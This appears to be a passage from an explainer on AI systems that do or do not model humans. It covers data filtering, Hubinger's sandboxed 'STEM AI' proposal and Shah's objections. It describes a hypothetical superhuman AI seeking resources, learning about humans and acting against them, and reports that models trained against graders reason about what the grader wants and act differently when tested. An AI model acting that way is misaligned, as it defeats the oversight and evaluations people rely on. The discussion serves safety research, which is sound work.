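Filtering out human models would also be much harder than filtering out biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. By that reasoning, one could remove Nadia's dislike of semicolons from the training data fairly easily, but the fact that people can be wrong about where things are would be harder to remove because it is implicit in almost every story. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model trained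 on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional quotations.

### STEM AI

Developers can avoid most of this by never training a system on human text. In Hubinger's version, "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), they would train the system only on abstract problems in these fields and inspect its internal activity to check that it never thinks about anything outside those problems.

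Hubinger doesn't think the sandbox is enough, because an AI that considers only what is inside the sandbox might still build another AI that considers what is outside. He suggests that developers could also prevent the AI from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, or make sure any such process is "myopic", meaning it chooses outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. He hopes both would be easier in an AI that doesn't model people, since modelling agents may make an AI more like an agent itself.

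Soon after *Thoughts on Human Models* was published, Shah made his main objection, which was that systems that do not model humans would be much less useful. He treated information about what people want as a way to narrow down all the things an AI could do. Each bit halves the options, so 20 bits narrow a million options to about one. The most useful AI will have the most of this information, but an AI that knows that much about what people want can model them.

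He thought developers would give up this usefulness only in unusual circumstances, such as very strong global coordination or one group being far ahead of everyone else. A group that far ahead would presumably want to use its lead to make the world safe, but its AI couldn't consider how people would react to a plan, so humans would have to do the planning.

Hubinger is more optimistic about the benefits. He thinks advances in areas like protein folding and nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI produce, and might give their owners enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other AI safe. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of an AI doing superhuman scientific work without human models, but he doubted that developers could get general scientific reasoning that way, because learning from humans how to reason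 is much easier than discovering it from scratch.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that people, or systems that don't model people, would also have to turn each useful task into a precise one that doesn't refer to humans. This seems feasible for designing a protein that binds to a certain molecule, but much less so for designing a transit system.

Hubinger's biggest reservation about STEM AI was that it couldn't help with AI safety research, which requires thinking about humans. It might produce powerful technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without helping anyone control it. Developers could direct STEM AI towards technology that might help indirectly, such as copying human brains into computers, but he was unsure whether that would work. Garrabrant had a similar idea, which he called silly but concrete. Such an AI would invent brain scanning, and simulated people would then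 work on the hard questions.

Shah also objected that the AI might not stay ignorant of humans. He thought STEM AI would be the safer choice if it were somewhat smarter than humans, but he was far more afraid of it if it were much smarter. If it had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about humans very quickly and act against them. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to use such systems forever, and that they would only need to be safe long enough to produce something that helps.

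The filtering experiments give Shah's worry some support, because better models needed less data to learn what their developers had withheld. However, researchers gave the models that data. An AI whose only connection to the world is a list of equations would first have to find such data itself, so the sandbox may matter more than the AI's initial ignorance.

### Verdicts on three systems

| System | Highest grade with good evidence | Target |
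| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | None, except perhaps regularities in the rules of chess | Any opponent |
| Language model trained only on human text | Explicit model of a mind, at least in simple stories | Humans in general, populations, and individuals the text describes |
| The same model after training against an automated grader | The same, plus at least a simple representation of what the grader wants | The same, plus the grader |

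The claim that AlphaZero does not model humans rests on what went into its training, rather than on a test that might have missed something. Its developers can list all of those inputs, and only the rules of chess came from people. It is hard to see how anyone could learn about human beliefs from those rules. AlphaZero's search considers opponents, but not specifically human ones. The main unknown is how fast it would learn about people if someone trained it further on human games. It would have a big advantage over an untrained network because it can already play chess, so a fair experiment would compare how fast it learns to predict real human mistakes with how fast it learns to predict equally bad moves that people don't make.

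It isn't credible to claim that a language model trained on human text does not model humans at all, because it is trained to predict what people write. The best evidence for an explicit model of a mind is the experiment by Prakash and colleagues on how a model tracks what characters believe. That model probably learned to do this from text alone, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the model had also been trained as an assistant. Nobody knows how well a model trained only on text tracks a real person's beliefs over a long conversation, or whether it ever simulates anyone in enough detail to matter morally. It is more plausible to claim that such a model hasn't learned a particular rater's habits from feedback, because no human scores its outputs during training on text, although it may have read about raters.

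Training against an automated grader makes even that narrower claim hard to defend. Whether the late checkpoint of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments, which lets them behave differently when tested. This is good evidence that the system models the grader, but not that the training taught it anything new about humans. People wrote the tests and marking schemes, so the system could have learned something about those people, but nobody has measured how much. It is also unknown whether such a system could predict its grader's verdicts on new kinds of evidence.
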